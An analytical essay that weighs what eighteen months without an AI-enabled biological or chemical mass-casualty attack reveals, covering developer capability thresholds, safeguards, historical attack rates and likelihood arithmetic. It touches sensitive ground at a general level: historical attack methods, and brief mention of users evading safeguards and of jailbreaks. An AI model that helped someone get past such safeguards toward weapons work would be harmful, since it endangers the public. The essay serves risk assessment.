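# What the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks since 2025 shows

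## Which models crossed the thresholds, and what has not happened since?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text, including text about microbiology and chemistry. Their developers therefore test new models for their ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies released their models on the ground that none was good enough at this to need special protection. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could no longer rule out that the model needed such protection. OpenAI made a similar declaration in July, and Google DeepMind made a more limited one in August.

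The companies have since released stronger models. As of late November 2026, eighteen months after the release of Opus 4, nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty attack that such a model made possible.

The declarations matter because once a company concedes that its model might help someone make a weapon, its assurance of safety depends on safeguards that work. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described OpenAI's safeguards in July 2025 as "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI was now calling its system safe because of those safeguards, and no longer only because the system lacked the dangerous ability.

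### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and at which a model must have stronger protections. Anthropic defines its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these rules themselves, run most of the tests and announce the results.

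Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when models reach its thresholds and also, as Anthropic put it when it released Opus 4, "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". A company can therefore make a precautionary crossing, in which it treats a model as past a threshold without having shown that it is. An affirmed crossing is a stronger claim, in which the company states, as its own judgement, that the model has the ability.

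AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a package of protections triggered by an ability it calls CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that a model has reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly assist" people who have only "basic STEM backgrounds" and want to make, acquire or use such weapons. A basic STEM background here means something like an undergraduate science degree.

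OpenAI calls its corresponding level High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, defines High as the point where a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This refers to harm from known weapons (Fortune, 2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at this level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability, the level above, could open new ones.

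Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the relevant one is CBRN Uplift Level 1. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) defines this level as a model's ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", giving that actor "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

"Uplift" in that name is the field's term for how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. All three companies mean something similar, but their baselines differ slightly. Google DeepMind compares the user with someone who has no generative AI. Anthropic aims its protections at help beyond what is already possible without language models, and it does not try to suppress single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

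None of the definitions contains a number. They use the words "significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantial", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed the threshold. The definitions also cover different stages of an attack. Google DeepMind's mentions mass casualties, while a model would meet Anthropic's by helping someone obtain a weapon, even if that person never managed to use it. Crossing a threshold was therefore never a forecast that an attack would follow. The closest thing to a forecast is Fortune's inference from OpenAI's framework that attacks by non-state groups might become more likely and more frequent. But if the rate of attacks starts very low, it can rise a lot before anyone sees one.

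In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy, and its later documents use two levels that cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is similar to the old threshold. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it by "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy's changes, documents a change in CB-2's wording, from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to substituting for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

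These levels require safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with weapons. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and banning abusive ones, and limiting who gets access. Opus 4 came with classifiers, which are separate language models that read a conversation as it happens and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to other weapons. Anthropic also introduced or tightened more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without any filters.

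### The declarations

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 provisionally in May 2025. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, but the company had not finished working out what those results meant. It reserved the right to remove the protections if the model turned out not to meet the threshold.

On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology as a precaution. It had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice in the way the threshold describes. But it argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp", and that a series of gains that each looked minor could take a model past the threshold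 without any single release standing out. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for the thinking version of GPT-5 in August.

The earliest biological and chemical alert that Google DeepMind is known to have published concerns Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card is dated 1 August 2025. This was a weaker declaration than the other two. The company's early warning evaluations are designed to trigger an alert when a model approaches the critical level, and Deep Think triggered one. The company left open whether the model had reached that level, pending "further study", and added safeguards in the meantime.

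*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, described all these steps as precautionary. It called the evidence that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons "limited and contested".

Anthropic's statements about its models' capabilities became firmer during 2026, though not quite steadily. In February, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", a firmer reason than doubt alone, as Transformer reported in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April, and *Section 2*, a third-party online summary of it, lists the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed". In June, Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short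 of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classed Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. In September, it wrote of Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though with some uncertainty.

The difference between "treat" and "judge" may be unintentional, but it is the only public evidence of which kind of crossing the company meant, so the table relies on it.

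| Date | Model | Level | What the developer declared | Kind of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | OpenAI had no definitive evidence but applied the safeguards | Precautionary |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Google DeepMind reported an early warning and left the level itself undetermined | Precautionary (alert only) |
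| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | High | OpenAI repeated its wording for ChatGPT agent | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ASL-3 protections | Anthropic cited demonstrated capabilities, according to Transformer | Close to affirmed |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Threshold likely crossed, according to *Section 2* | Affirmed as likely |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities | Precautionary by its wording |
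| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities | Precautionary by its wording |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities | Affirmed, with some uncertainty |

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios that the company's models had still not reached a critical capability level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She may have been applying a slightly different standard from the one used in August 2025, because Google DeepMind revised its framework that September (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Her answer does not contradict Anthropic's, which concerns different models and a different definition. But the phrase "the models crossed the thresholds" is too loose to describe all three companies.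 Anthropic judged that its models had crossed, OpenAI treated its models in 2025 as if they had, as a precaution, and Google says its models have not.

The period of exposure is eighteen months if counted from the first precautionary crossing, but less than three months if counted from the first crossing that a developer plainly affirmed. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, and its general-access counterpart, Claude Fable 5.1, runs behind biological safeguards. No member of the public has had any model in the table from its developer without safeguards, except by bypassing them.

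### What has not happened

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known biological or chemical mass-casualty attack enabled by a model that its developer treats as past one of these thresholds. "Mass-casualty" here means at least ten deaths. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by Transformer's count, would qualify, but the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, would not.

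Sources from different points in the window report no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. In February 2026 Transformer wrote that AI-enabled biological attacks had not happened yet, which covers smaller attacks too but not chemical ones. In September the Greek news site enikos.gr relayed a New York Times analysis saying that AI had not yet enabled a lone user to make deadly pathogens. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October, found no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative. That finding is narrower because it covers only AI acting without a human attacker. The same outlet's roundup of biological-threat news for 21 November, *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, lists no attack either. A roundup is weak evidence that there were no small or failed plots, but stronger evidence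 that no chatbot-linked attack killed ten or more people, since such an attack would lead the news everywhere.

An attack would count as an exception only if someone deliberately used a biological or chemical agent, at least ten people died of it, and a model of the kind in the table gave the attacker real uplift at any stage from choosing the agent to releasing it. Release is included because attackers have failed at that stage. Aum Shinrikyo had sarin but dispersed it badly, by puncturing plastic bags on trains.

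Several reported events fall short of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that he used AI in the planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). Nothing public connects the alleged plot with biological or chemical agents. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes five attempts, recently disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their countries and asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The same article mentions AI-designed viruses that scientists have grown in laboratories as research.

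An attack with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, would be a harder case. If the developer had never declared that the model had crossed a threshold, the observation would still be true as worded, but it would offer very little reassurance.

The condition about uplift is the most likely to cause problems. An attack is AI-enabled only if AI helped the attacker do more than he could have done with a search engine and a few textbooks. Investigators who found a chatbot's answers on his laptop would know that he had used it, but not what he could have managed without it. People will probably disagree about whether the first real candidate for an exception counts as one.

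"Not publicly known" is also weaker than "did not happen". A deliberate release of a pathogen can look like a natural outbreak, and in the November roundup Homeland Security Newswire quoted the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which studies American preparedness, as finding that the country is still not fully ready to establish who was responsible for the next biological attack. Authorities might also recognise an attack but never learn that a model played a part, or learn this and keep it secret. This last possibility seems the most likely way for the statement to be wrong, because a chat history is easier to hide than ten deaths from nerve agent. Foiled plots are even easier to keep secret. A plot now under way, with months of work ahead of it, would leave no public trace.

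### Four readings of the absence

One reading of the absence is that the companies released powerful models step by step, learned from how people used and misused each one, and fixed weaknesses before anyone died, a practice called iterative deployment. Another is that the companies set their thresholds conservatively, so that a model could cross one without giving an untrained person what an attack requires. A third is that the models could have enabled an attack, but safeguards stopped the people who would have carried one out. The last is that the absence is weak evidence about the models' abilities, because attackers are so rare, preparation so slow and laboratory work so hard that eighteen months without an attack were likely whatever the models could do.

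Each has support in what informed people, including the companies, have said. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 hoping that it would "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug" the protections in use, which is a small-scale form of iterative deployment. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times, according to enikos.gr, that models like Claude have a relatively limited net effect on present biological risk. If he is right, the thresholds came early. Google DeepMind noted in the same model card that announced its early warning that carrying out such a threat in the real world is prone to failure and requires restricted materials and specialised skill. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it".

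These readings are compatible. A model might be useless to a beginner but quite useful to a disgruntled virologist. Conservative thresholds would then explain why beginners have not attacked, and safeguards might help explain why virologists have not. Attackers could also be rare, in which case neither the thresholds nor the safeguards would explain much of the absence of attacks.

However, crediting one of them with the absence of attacks leaves less to credit to the others. If a model could not have helped a given person, blocking that person's questions prevented no attack. If nobody with serious intent tried, the safeguards were never tested against a real attacker, however well they performed against the researchers paid to break them. Learning by release is the most dependent of the four, because a company can learn only from what it observes. It can study blocked requests and reported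 weaknesses, but if nobody attempted an attack, it cannot learn whether it would have stopped one.

The readings also differ in what they predict besides attacks. If the thresholds were conservative, untrained people given a model with its safeguards removed should still fail in the laboratory. If safeguards prevented attacks, company records should include cases where a refusal or a ban stopped someone who had both the intent and the skill to do harm, and who did not go elsewhere. If the absence of attacks carries little information, the years before these models existed should look much like the eighteen months since.

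## How often did such attacks happen before, and how long did they take to prepare?

Before these models existed, eighteen months without a biological attack that killed ten people was normal, because terrorists had not carried one out for at least half a century. Chemical attacks were more common and killed more people, but many happened during wars, and the attackers mostly used substances they could buy or steal, such as acid and chlorine.

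### Counting the attacks

Most published counts draw on the Global Terrorism Database, the University of Maryland's list of terrorist attacks since 1970. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched it for attacks with biological agents and found 33 worldwide between 1970 and 2019. Together these injured 806 people and killed nine, so no single attack killed ten.

Thirty-three attacks in fifty years averages one every eighteen months, which is the length of the observation window so far, counting from the release of Opus 4 in May 2025. A window of that length would therefore contain one biological attack on average, most likely with no deaths. There were probably fewer attackers than attacks, because 21 of the 33 took place in the United States and investigators suspect one person of most of those. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie,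 2017) compares several other estimates, which range from 0.35 to 3.5 biological incidents a year, but many of those incidents were hoaxes or threats. States have caused far more casualties. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns averaged 330 each, according to the same article.

The Maryland database lists far more chemical attacks. Over the same fifty years, Tin and Ciottone (2022), in *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events*, found 292 attacks in which a chemical was the main weapon, an average of about nine every year and a half. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* uses the same database but reports more attacks and three times as many deaths. Part of the gap probably comes from whether analysts class a truck bomb carrying chlorine as mainly a chemical weapon or mainly a bomb. In Iraq, for example, insurgents killed 115 people in 15 chlorine attacks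 and truck bombings in 2006 and 2007, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*.

A separate database at the same university covers ideologically motivated plots as well as attacks, but leaves out purely criminal poisonings. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that the database holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks.

| Count | Years | Biological | Chemical |
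|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues; Tin and Ciottone | 1970–2019 | 33 attacks, 9 deaths | 292 attacks, 284 deaths |
| *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* | 1970–2018 | 31 attacks, 9 deaths | 347 attacks, 921 deaths |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | 28 attacks or attempts | About 237 attacks or attempts |

Most of the attacks in Binder's database killed nobody. As far as public sources show, 65 of the 284 attacks killed at least one person, and the death toll is uncertain for 28. Binder could confirm 546 deaths from the agents themselves over 35 years.

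Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a pattern from earlier research, in which chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in the death toll. For 65 fatal attacks, this gives about 20 that killed at least ten people, or roughly one every twenty months. The true number is probably lower, because the same pattern implies six or seven attacks that each killed at least a hundred people, and those alone would have killed more than Binder's whole total, though that total is a minimum.

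The number of attacks varies widely from year to year, which averages like these don't show. DeLuca, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, found about 6 chemical attacks a year up to 2011 and almost 25 a year from then until 2017. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found a peak of 32 incidents in 2016 and only 3 to 5 a year in 2020 and 2021. The two teams count slightly different things, but both trace much of the rise to the Middle East. Binder attributes the surge of 2014 to 2017 to the Islamic State, and links two earlier surges to Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and al-Qaeda in Iraq. The number of chemical attacks in any eighteen months seems to depend mostly on whether an organisation like these is active.

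The last few years before the declarations are probably a better comparison than the fifty-year average. Every attack in Binder's database since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. The database records no attack or attempted attack with a living pathogen since 2011. The biological attacks since then all used toxins, which are poisons made by organisms and cannot spread from person to person. Outside the war in Ukraine, then, the years just before the window look much like the window itself. However, Binder's team stopped collecting data in June 2024, almost a year before the window opens.

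Chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by eight or nine to one, so the absence of a deadly chemical attack is slightly more informative than the absence of a biological one. The difference is small because an AI model could have helped very little with most of the chemical attacks on record. The most common weapon in Tin and Ciottone's list is acid. Only four of their 292 chemical attacks involved sarin, VX or another nerve agent, compared with 33 biological attacks in the same database.

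### Three attacks

In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, tried to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. About a dozen people took part. The commune was rich, but the plot cost next to nothing because the commune already had a medical laboratory. The central technical figure was a nurse. The group went from idea to attack within months. In August its members made two county officials ill, apparently as a trial, and in September and October they contaminated food in ten restaurants with salmonella. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reports that 751 people fell ill and none died. This episode would account for more than nine-tenths of the injuries in Tin and colleagues' count.

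Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned the real cause about a year later, and only because the commune fell apart. Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides, and the police searched the commune's laboratory and found the matching strain. Federal and state epidemiologists did not publish their full account in a medical journal until 1997, partly because they feared copycats.

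Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. It had about ten thousand followers in Japan, and estimates of its assets run as high as a billion dollars. Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate research in virology, led its biological work, and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, led its chemical work.

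The cult's biological programme failed. It began in 1990, soon after the cult's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election, and within months members were driving around Tokyo spraying what they believed to be botulinum toxin. In the summer of 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a roof in the city, and neighbours complained about the smell, but the anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from any of these attempts.

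The chemical programme started in earnest in 1993 and got further than the biological one. It is often said to have cost around 30 million dollars. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule against it in a land dispute. Seven people died within days, and an eighth died in 2008 after fourteen years in a coma. The police identified the sarin within a week, but they suspected a local man, the husband of the eighth victim. The subway attack followed in March 1995, about two years after the chemical work began and five years after the biological work did. The cult prepared it in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid. The police identified the poison within hours and searched the cult's buildings two days later.

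The anthrax attack of 2001 did not take a large group or much money. Someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two United States senators in two batches, in September and October, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Doctors diagnosed the first case about two and a half weeks after the first batch went out, and some officials thought at first that the patient had caught the disease naturally. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth several million dollars. In August 2008 the government said the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who had worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army for about two decades. He had killed himself days earlier, so no court tested the case. A panel of the National Academies concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove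 where the spores came from.

If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, his preparation probably took weeks. The FBI cited the unusual late hours he worked in his laboratory in August, September and October 2001. But he would have drawn on twenty years of practice, and on equipment and material the government had paid for.

Money seems to have mattered less than the right kind of skill. Aum spent millions and employed scientists with graduate training, yet its biological weapons hurt nobody. One government employee with almost no budget probably carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Binder reaches a similar view from the wider record, in which the few people who pursued sophisticated biological agents were criminals with inside access.

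The 2001 anthrax letters also show the risk of reading too much into an absence of attacks. Looking back on that year, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies described them as the first success with a classical biological warfare agent. In August 2001, there was no precedent for them. The centre concluded that the absence so far of a mass-fatality attack with such materials does not rule one out "tomorrow".

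### Why so few people try

In Tin and colleagues' count, about one in 5,000 terrorist attacks was biological. Few people choose terrorism, and several things have to coincide in one person or group before they turn to biological attacks.

Few people, even among those who use violence for a cause, want to kill large numbers indiscriminately. The Rajneeshees wanted to make voters sick, and most of the attacks in Binder's database killed nobody. Aum is one of very few exceptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found a couple of others, including an American group called R.I.S.E., which hoped to save nature by killing most of humanity with disease.

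People who want to kill many others usually have easier ways to do it. A month after the Tokyo attack, two men with a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, for a tiny fraction of what Aum had spent. Most attackers are presumably not drawn to a weapon that is slow, unreliable and dangerous to handle. However, Binder notes that researchers still poorly understand how attackers choose between these weapons and conventional ones, and he recommends more research.

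Those who choose biological or chemical weapons anyway mostly lack the skill. Binder found that violent non-state actors generally have no significant chemical or biological training. By his percentages, around 130 of the 593 events involved a biological agent, but only 28 of those, roughly one in five, got as far as an attack or an attempt. For chemical agents the proportion was about half. These figures suggest how often lack of skill stops such actors, but it doesn't explain every case, because the police broke up some of the plots.

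According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. That adds up to well over 100,000 people since 2001. If a lack of knowledge were all that prevented biological attacks, we would expect some of them to have carried one out. Yet it is hard to name an American biologist who has killed anyone this way, apart from Ivins, who finished his doctorate long before 2001. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

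This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce attacks, but it doesn't show how many people without the skill would attack if they had it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focused on those people in his reply in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer quotes. He wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Until now, almost everyone with the skill to make a biological weapon has completed a doctorate, which takes years of patient work under supervision and usually leaves them with a career to lose. If a model could supply the skill directly, people could have it without that training, and the good behaviour of biologists would no longer be a guide to how people with their abilities would behave. Amodei also worries that such help could let the rare malicious expert do more damage.

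The reply is logically sound, but its strength depends on how many such people exist. As a rough indication, Binder's database contains 309 events that stopped short of an attack, about nine a year worldwide across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So frustrated attackers do exist, but few are publicly known. Others may never have started because they assumed they would fail, and no database can include them.

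Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk of one narrow kind of attack, in which a lone person or a very small group makes a virus that starts an epidemic. He estimated that about 150,000 people hold doctorates in laboratory biology and that a fifth of them could make a suitable virus, compared with 1% of people with science degrees and 0.1% of a broader group. After allowing for those the authorities would catch, he estimated that about 89,000 people worldwide could do it, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. He assumed that hardly any of them would try, with about 0.3 attempts a year per million people among those with doctorates. He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, or about once in 670 years, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their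 median estimate was 0.1%.

Righetti's assumptions about motive are the opposite of Amodei's. In his model, a capable biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try to make a virus as a capable science graduate, and thirty times as likely as anyone else. He may well be right about this and Amodei right about restraint, because an angry virologist would naturally think of a virus, while an angry person with no training would think of a gun. The important question is whether untrained people would choose a virus instead once an AI model made it look feasible. Righetti allows for some of this in his scenario of a capable AI assistant, where the willingness of people without doctorates doubles, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, and the yearly chance of an epidemic reaches about 1%. Amodei's fear implies that their willingness would much more than double. There is very little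 evidence either way, since nobody has yet observed a large group of people who suddenly gained this ability without training.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, lean towards Amodei's view on the direction of the effect. They judge that AI help with planning would probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, and they cite documented plots in which attackers used AI. They do not estimate the size of either increase, and they expect the physical work of carrying out an attack to remain a serious barrier. Laboratory experiments are the way to measure how serious that barrier is today.

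### Slow preparation and late discovery

The three attacks took anywhere from weeks to years to prepare, depending heavily on what the attackers already had. A plot like the Rajneeshees', or one by an insider like Ivins, would fit easily into eighteen months. An organisation that began from nothing and moved at Aum's pace would probably not have finished in that time. Aum's deadly attack in Matsumoto came about a year after it began serious chemical work, but four years after its first attempts with biology. A similar group that started on the day Anthropic released Opus 4, and took as long as Aum did to attack the Tokyo subway, would strike in the spring of 2030.

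The comparison is even less informative for the newest models, because hardly anyone could have planned, equipped and carried out an attack in the weeks since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

A model good enough to be dangerous might also shorten the preparation, so Aum's timetable may be the wrong one to use. Aum lost years to mistakes that a competent adviser might have caught, including its choice of a harmless anthrax strain. But it also spent time recruiting, buying equipment, putting up buildings and practising, which advice speeds up much less. Faster preparation would make the absence of attacks more informative about strong models, since their effects should show up sooner. It is unclear how much time a model would save, and we cannot work it out from the three historical cases.

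An attack that has already happened may also be missing from the record. The Oregon outbreak made hundreds of people ill in one small town, yet it took a year to establish that it was deliberate. Aum's anthrax spraying went unrecognised for about two years, until the police had arrested the people who did it. In Matsumoto the authorities knew quickly that someone had made a nerve agent, but they suspected the wrong man for months. Binder's researchers search again through the years back to 2000 each time they update their database, because cases often come to light long after the event.

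The size of an attack affects whether people recognize it as one. Ten sudden deaths from a nerve agent would be hard to mistake for anything else, but a contagious disease can pass for a natural outbreak. *From pandemics to preparedness* raises the possibility of engineered viruses that make deliberate killings look like natural deaths. That remains speculative, but the salmonella outbreak passed as an accident even though the bacteria were not engineered.

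Even when the cause is clear, the culprit and any tools he used may stay unknown for years. Investigators learned most of what they know about Aum's methods from searches, confessions and trials after the arrests, and they would most likely learn of a chatbot's role in an attack at the same stage. If someone today mailed anthrax letters like those of 2001 and stayed hidden as long as that sender did, the public might not learn until 2033 whether a model had helped him.

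## How much can a year and a half without an attack tell us?

Eighteen months without an attack is good evidence that AI models do not now cause several mass-casualty attacks a year, but it is almost no evidence on whether they have raised the yearly risk of a very deadly attack from, say, 0.3% to 1.5%. Most published forecasts fall in or near that range.

The absence of an event is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made the event likely. Suppose a family fits a cheaper lock to its front door in a village that has one burglary every fifty years. If nobody breaks in during the next eighteen months, the family has learned almost nothing about the lock. If the family lived on a street where burglars try every door once a week, the same eighteen months would show that the lock is good.

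### The arithmetic of a quiet period

Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a period without attacks had a 90% chance under one hypothesis and a 30% chance under the other, the ratio would be three in favour of the first. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then put 75% on the first. A ratio close to one should barely change anyone's estimate.

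For attacks, these probabilities depend on the attack rate. If attacks occur at a rate of r per year and we divide a period of T years into n short slices, each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing an attack. The chance that every slice is empty is then about (1 − rT/n) raised to the power n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

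T is 1.5 years, the time since the release of Opus 4. The last column of the table uses T = 0.5, which applies if attackers need a year to prepare.

| Attack rate | Chance of no attack in 18 months | Chance of no attack in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 1.5% a year | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| 10% a year | 86% | 95% |
| One every two years | 47% | 78% |
| One a year | 22% | 61% |
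| Two a year | 5% | 37% |
| Six a year | 0.01% | 5% |

Eighteen months without an attack is 1.02 times as likely if the annual chance of one is 0.3% as it is if the chance is 1.5%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore move less than half a percentage point toward the lower one. Statisticians often treat a likelihood ratio of ten as strong evidence, and reaching it would take about 190 years without an attack.

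High rates are a different matter. If AI-enabled attacks happened twice a year on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none by now. By the usual 95% standard, then, the record excludes rates above about two a year and leaves everything below that open. (A handy shortcut for this ceiling is to divide three by the number of quiet years.)

Applying the same shortcut to the half-century before these models, when no terrorist is known to have killed ten people with a biological agent, gives a ceiling of 6% a year. AI could therefore have multiplied the rate of such attacks about thirtyfold since May 2025, from 6% a year to two attacks a year, without making eighteen months with no attack surprising by this standard. Chemical attacks were common enough to allow a tighter limit. If chemical and biological attacks that killed at least ten people happened about once every twenty months,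 which is probably an overestimate, the record rules out AI having more than roughly quadrupled their combined rate.

The formula assumes that attacks are independent, that their rate stays constant and that somebody notices every attack. None of these assumptions is quite true. Attacks come in clusters, as they did when the Islamic State was using chemical weapons. For the same long-run average, clustering makes eighteen months without an attack more likely than the formula gives, and so less informative. Missed attacks also make such a gap less informative. If investigators recognised only half of all AI-enabled attacks, the ceiling would double to four a year.

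### What forecasters expected

The rates of 0.3% and 1.5% come from a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios about what language models could do in tests in early 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% before considering any scenario, and 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

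The median expert in the survey estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With two safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

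A threefold cut in the risk of an epidemic is a very good reason to want those measures. But on these estimates, eighteen months without an epidemic would be 99.4% likely with them and 98.1% likely without. It would take about 270 years without an epidemic for that record to be ten times as likely with the measures as without them. So even if safeguards of this kind are working, nobody can infer it from the absence of an epidemic.

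These forecasts concern 2028, which is a more basic obstacle to testing them against the record so far. The institute left about two years between the models' gaining an ability and the year for which it asked about harm.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), biosecurity experts and virologists. Its question about 2028 was similar, but also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The question included laboratory accidents, so estimates for deliberate attacks alone would have been lower. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of participants gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The 0.005% and 1% estimates differ by a factor of 200, yet eighteen months without an attack favor the lower one by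 a likelihood ratio of only about 1.015.

The participants then learned that, in a randomised trial, AI models had helped beginners with laboratory work less than most participants had expected. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest did not change them. The median fell to 0.2%. Some may have changed their estimates partly because they saw one another's forecasts, but they still seem to have learned more from the eight-week trial than they could from eighteen months without an attack.

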